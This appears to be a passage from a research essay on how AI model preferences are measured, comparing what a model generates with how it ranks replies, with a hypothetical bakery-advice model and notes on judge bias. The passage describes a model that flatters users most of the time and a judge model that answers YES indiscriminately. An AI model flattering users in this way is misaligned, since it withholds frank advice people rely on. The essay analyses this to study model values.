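The best predictor of a model's behavior is how it has behaved in the same setting. Someone who asks the bakery model for advice will probably get flattery, whatever the model says in a comparison. Its judgments become relevant if they influence what it sends. Suppose 20 percent of the model's replies are frank, and a developer has it write two replies and send the one it ranks higher. Both replies are frank 4 percent of the time, and exactly one is frank 32 percent of the time. Since the model picks the frank reply in 90 percent of these mixed pairs, the share of frank replies sent rises to about 33 percent. Most users would still receive flattery, because both replies are flattering 64 percent of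 the time.

In reward learning, the target is usually people's preferences, and the model's own ranking matters only as a way to measure them. A developer who collects AI feedback therefore needs to know which mode's labels best match careful human judgments of similar replies, and can find out by collecting some of those judgments and comparing each mode's labels with them. The developer can do this without settling whether the bakery model really values frankness.

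A judge with a consistent bias can still be useful. The small Qwen model answered "YES" every time, so its verdicts were worthless, but its probabilities became informative once Villuri and colleagues moved the cutoff. A bias that depends on an answer's content is harder to correct. If a judge overrates confident advice only on subjects it knows little about, the developer needs human labels on those subjects to find the problem.

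Using people as the standard leaves a similar conflict between modes. Tversky and colleagues found that people rank the same options differently when they price them than when they choose between them. A bakery owner might rate the flattering reply higher on the day and wish a year later that someone had mentioned the rent. The developer has to decide which of those judgments to use before measuring how well a model predicts it. The arguments about conduct, reflection and constructed preference then apply to the bakery owner as well, and the owner, unlike the model, has savings at stake.

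Learning what the model itself values is the most demanding purpose. Language agents use a language model to form and carry out plans, which they write in ordinary language. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that such agents could have beliefs and desires under many philosophical accounts of those states. Accounts that require a humanlike inner organization might rule this out. Even under the permissive accounts, answers from only one mode, generating or judging, would be weak evidence of what the model values, because models take on roles so easily.

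Agreement across modes would be stronger evidence, especially if the model kept making the same choice when it had to give something up, as in some of Tagliabue and Dung's experiments. Researchers could have the bakery model choose to write either a frank reply followed by a long, tedious task or a flattering reply with no task afterwards. They could then vary the length of the task and the wording of the options, and check whether the model's comparisons predict the point at which it switches to the flattering reply. If they don't, its high ranking of frank replies may still be a good label for training another model, but it would be poor evidence that the model itself values frankness.
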